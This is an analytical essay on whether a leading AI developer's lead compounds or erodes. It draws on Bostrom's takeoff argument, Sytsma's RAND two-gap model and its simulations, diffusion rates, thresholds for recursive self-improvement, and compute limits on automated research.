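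In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the frontrunner's lead with the length of the "takeoff", the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, rivals a few months behind go through it at almost the same time. The lags in his table of earlier technology races suggested that in a takeoff lasting months or years, the frontrunner could either finish before its rivals start or overlap with them.

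Bostrom also thought the lead could grow during the takeoff. At first, people do most of the work of improving the system, but after a point he called the crossover, the system does most of it. The first project to pass the crossover speeds up while its rivals continue at the old pace.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that a modest lead could be decisive even if progress is gradual. When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, an eight-month lead is a gap of about 9 points. If progress became four times as fast and the lead stayed at eight months, the gap would be 37 points, as much as developers now gain in two years and eight months. Kokotajlo also pointed out that a leader could keep its own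 discoveries secret while using everything its rivals publish.

His argument works only if the lag stays about the same length in months. If AI also helps followers copy four times as fast, the lag falls to two months and the gap is no wider than before. AI could speed up some parts of copying, such as reading papers and writing code, much more than others, such as getting chips.

There is a little evidence on this from 2024, when the frontier's speed on the Epoch index almost doubled. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four, rather than halving. This fits Kokotajlo's assumption, although the index changed between the two estimates.

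### A model that allows both outcomes

Sytsma's model for RAND shows what has to be true for a lead to shrink. It follows two economies, a leader and a follower, and two gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI. Both are logarithms, so zero means the two sides are level. After the leader's initial head start fades, the gaps change each year by

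change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz

The self-feedback terms λx and λz describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λx means diffusion closes the technology gap, and a positive one means better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The cross-effects are β, which describes how much wider use improves the technology, for instance by producing data and experience, and ρ, which describes how much better technology widens use.

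If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, leads shrink only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

When both self-feedback terms are negative, their sum is also negative, so only the second condition remains to be checked. A technology lead widens use, which in turn improves the technology. If β × ρ is smaller than λx × λz, diffusion shrinks the lead by more than this loop adds to it.

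In a case Sytsma calls the scaling wall, the self-feedback terms λx and λz are both −0.25, and the cross-effects β and ρ are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the self-feedback terms (0.0625) exceeds the product of the cross-effects (0.005), so the lead shrinks. If the leader starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, its technology lead falls below 4% after five years.

In another case, the development flywheel, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because the product of β and ρ, 0.81, is larger than the product of λx and λz, 0.04. Technology still diffuses, and on its own the technology gap would halve every three and a half years. But with unlimited hardware, the same 10% lead would make the leader's technology more than 20 times as good as the follower's after five years. A lead can therefore compound without any automated research if use and technology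 reinforce each other strongly enough.

A leader that lacks the hardware to run more AI benefits less from better technology, so a shortage can limit its lead. In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, λx and λz are −0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. With plentiful hardware this lead would grow, because λxλz (0.0225) is less than βρ (0.08), but a shortage limits that growth. A shortage can also protect the leader if its higher income lets it buy hardware faster than the follower can.

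### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and both fast and slow investment. He counted a run as showing extreme dominance if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Outcome, averaged over all 4,000 runs | Share |
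|---|---|
| Lead shrinks | 21% |
| Lead tends to grow, but the income gap stays below 100-fold | 28% |
| Income gap reaches 100-fold | 51% |

Runs in the middle row mostly had modest outcomes, and their leaders ended up about 30% richer on average. The length of the head start had little effect on whether leads shrank, but it affected how large they became. With fast investment, the gap reached 100-fold in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one.

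In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, λx was positive, meaning the leader's technology improved itself faster than it leaked. In 80 of the other 82 runs, the leader used its higher income to buy hardware, which widened use of its technology and improved it. The development flywheel alone produced only the remaining two, largely because a shortage of hardware usually stopped it early.

Leads grew in a high share of runs largely because of the range chosen for λx, −0.30 to +0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and because λz is always negative in these runs, any positive λx makes the lead grow when hardware is plentiful. So about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a self-reinforcing lead from the start. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) reached a 100-fold gap, and leads shrank in more than half. The simulations show how important self-improvement would be if it happened,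 but not that it is likely, and Sytsma doesn't claim otherwise.

The upper limit of +0.50 also assumes that only the leader automates its research. Sytsma starts from software progress that doubles effective compute every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms, and supposes that automation makes it four times as fast. He assumes that half of the additional progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of that survives diffusion:

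0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

This treats a steady speed-up as if it increased with the size of the lead. A leader that does research at four times the follower's speed gains about the same amount each year, so its lead, measured on a log scale, grows linearly, not exponentially. Even so, a technology lead that grew by 0.5 natural-log units a year would reach 100-fold in about nine years, so the assumption about who automates matters more than this error.

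Some other simplifications favour growing leads. The model keeps diffusion at the same proportional rate however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, leads that grow without limit in the model would settle at a large but finite size. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, and it measures income, which depends on much more than the ability to build AI.

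### Testing the speed of diffusion

The fastest diffusion in the simulations, a λx of −0.30, halves a technology gap in 2.3 years. Sytsma based this rate on studies of how quickly companies' research loses value; the standard assumption is 15% a year. Those studies measure diffusion only indirectly, because research can lose value when something better replaces it, even if no rival has learned from it.

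Evidence on copying suggests that a λx of −0.30 is too slow. Research managers surveyed in the 1980s expected a capable rival to duplicate a major unpatented product in about 23 months. At −0.30, a technology gap would shrink by only 44% in that time. Gan's diffusion rate for AI, 10.6% of the gap each month, is also faster than −0.30 and corresponds to a λx of about −1.3.

The two rates are not strictly comparable. Gan's rate covers only what the follower learns from the leader, while λx is the net result of diffusion and self-improvement. Gan also measures capability on a scale of research milestones, while Δx measures how productive AI is across an economy. And he derived his rate from forecasters' judgements about China. Still, the two rates differ by more than a factor of four, which is reason to check how faster diffusion would change the model's results.

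The next table takes λz, β and ρ at random from Sytsma's ranges, assumes plentiful hardware and calculates how often the lead would shrink.

| λx | Time for the technology gap to halve on its own | Share of cases in which the lead shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Never | 0% |
| −0.15 | 4.6 years | 15% |
| −0.30 | 2.3 years | 25% |
| −0.60 | 1.2 years | 40% |
| −1.3 | 6 months | 63% |

Faster diffusion makes a large difference, but with diffusion at −1.3, over a third of leads still grow. The development flywheel is one of them, because β × ρ is 0.81, which is greater than 1.3 × 0.2 = 0.26. Its growth rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3 a year. The stable gap would now shrink even with plentiful hardware.

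These shares depend on β and ρ, which Sytsma lets range from zero to one because he found no evidence on either. A high β would mean companies learn a lot from having more users. Benchmark data give some reason to doubt this for general capability, since Anthropic and Moonshot caught up with OpenAI's o3 while having far fewer users than OpenAI. If β is small, fast diffusion is enough to shrink most leads, unless automated research makes λx positive.

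### Signs that AI is speeding up its own development

Automated AI research is the most plausible way for leads to start compounding, and by some measures it has begun. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not independent. IFP, an American think tank, describes a project on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time.

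AI can do more of the research work without making progress faster. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace either. One possible reason is that the tasks AI has taken over were not holding research back.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. This is Yudkowsky's chain reaction in economic terms. Better AI makes research more productive, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI. Progress accelerates on its own if

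return to research × gain in research per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both have grown about threefold a year. They estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional index point has to make research more productive by at least about 15%.

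Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for experienced engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the actual gain per point is probably below 9%.

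It wouldn't take much to change the result, however:

- If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%. A fourfold productivity gain would then be enough, but a twofold gain, or about 4% a point, would not.
- Recent models may add more per point than earlier ones. If productivity went from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, each of those points added about 19%.
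- Research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

Two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Progress probably wasn't self-sustaining in mid-2026, but the estimates are too uncertain to show how far away self-sustaining progress is.

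Feedback below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. At 9% a point, the loop returns about 56% of each gain in efficiency, so repeated rounds multiply the original gain by about 2.3. If nothing leaked, a company with a lasting advantage in researchers and chips would end up with more than twice the efficiency lead it would have had without the feedback. At 4% a point, the multiplier is 1.4.

### Followers automate too

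A leader gains most from automated research while no one else has it. If followers can automate their own research once their models are good enough, that period lasts about as long as their lag behind the leader.

Suppose a follower is eight months behind a leader and both advance 14 index points a year, so the gap is 9.3 points. The leader then automates enough of its research to double its speed. Eight months later, the follower reaches the capability level at which the leader sped up, and doubles its speed too. By then the gap has grown to 18.7 points, which is still eight months at the new speed of 28 points a year. The lead is the same length in time but twice as large in capability, as Kokotajlo argued.

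A rough calculation with the inputs from Sytsma's upper limit gives a similar result. Without his allowance for diffusion, each additional multiple of today's research speed that the leader has over the follower adds about 0.7 a year to λx. Diffusion at Gan's rate subtracts 1.3. A leader working at four times today's speed would pull away from a follower working at today's speed, but not from a follower working at three times today's speed. The exact break-even point means little because this calculation carries over the error in how Sytsma treats a steady speed-up.

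How soon followers can automate depends partly on which models leaders sell or release. IFP warns that automation could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers the public. Followers would then have to wait until they could build their own.

Followers also have fewer chips. A smaller company can partly make up for a lack of compute by hiring good researchers, but once AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on how many copies of a model the company can run. DeepSeek, with between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's compute, could run proportionally fewer copies of an equally good model. Automation could therefore give the company with more chips an advantage in ideas too. In the example above, the follower's speed would then less than double, and the lag would keep growing.

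### Whether compute limits the leader

A leader may not be able to use all the ideas that automated researchers produce. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI, divides advances into those that help models of any size and those that help only large ones. Josephson's team tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. He estimates the Transformer's benefit at 10 to 50 times, but only at large scale.

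If the most valuable methods show their benefits only in large models, automated researchers need large experiments to find them, and more researchers won't help without more chips. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance, objects that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though there are now fewer training runs at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips. His own tests covered only the first stage of training, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, the source of most recent gains. But his results are consistent with the larger study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that most past gains in efficiency depended on scale.

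Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute. AI could then discover methods well beyond that limit, but models would stop improving until the company got more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that don't depend on that growth.

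Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. For example, if two processes each use half of the compute in training and AI nearly eliminates the compute that one of them needs, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of progress for this reason, and they think AI may get better at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, long before it does at others. A spurt would help the leader for a while, but followers could catch up once it ended.

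A leader with more compute still has an advantage over followers, because methods that need scale favour whoever has the most chips. Limits on compute therefore make the leader less likely to pull away suddenly, but also make it harder for followers to overtake.

The limits would loosen if better AI earned the leader enough money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback together with technological feedback. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields is enough for explosive growth within six years. The simulation covers total growth, not the gap between competitors, so it does not show that one developer would extend its lead. That would depend on who earned the additional income. If customers could switch to a rival eight months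 behind at a much lower price, the leader might not earn enough to keep buying chips faster than its followers.
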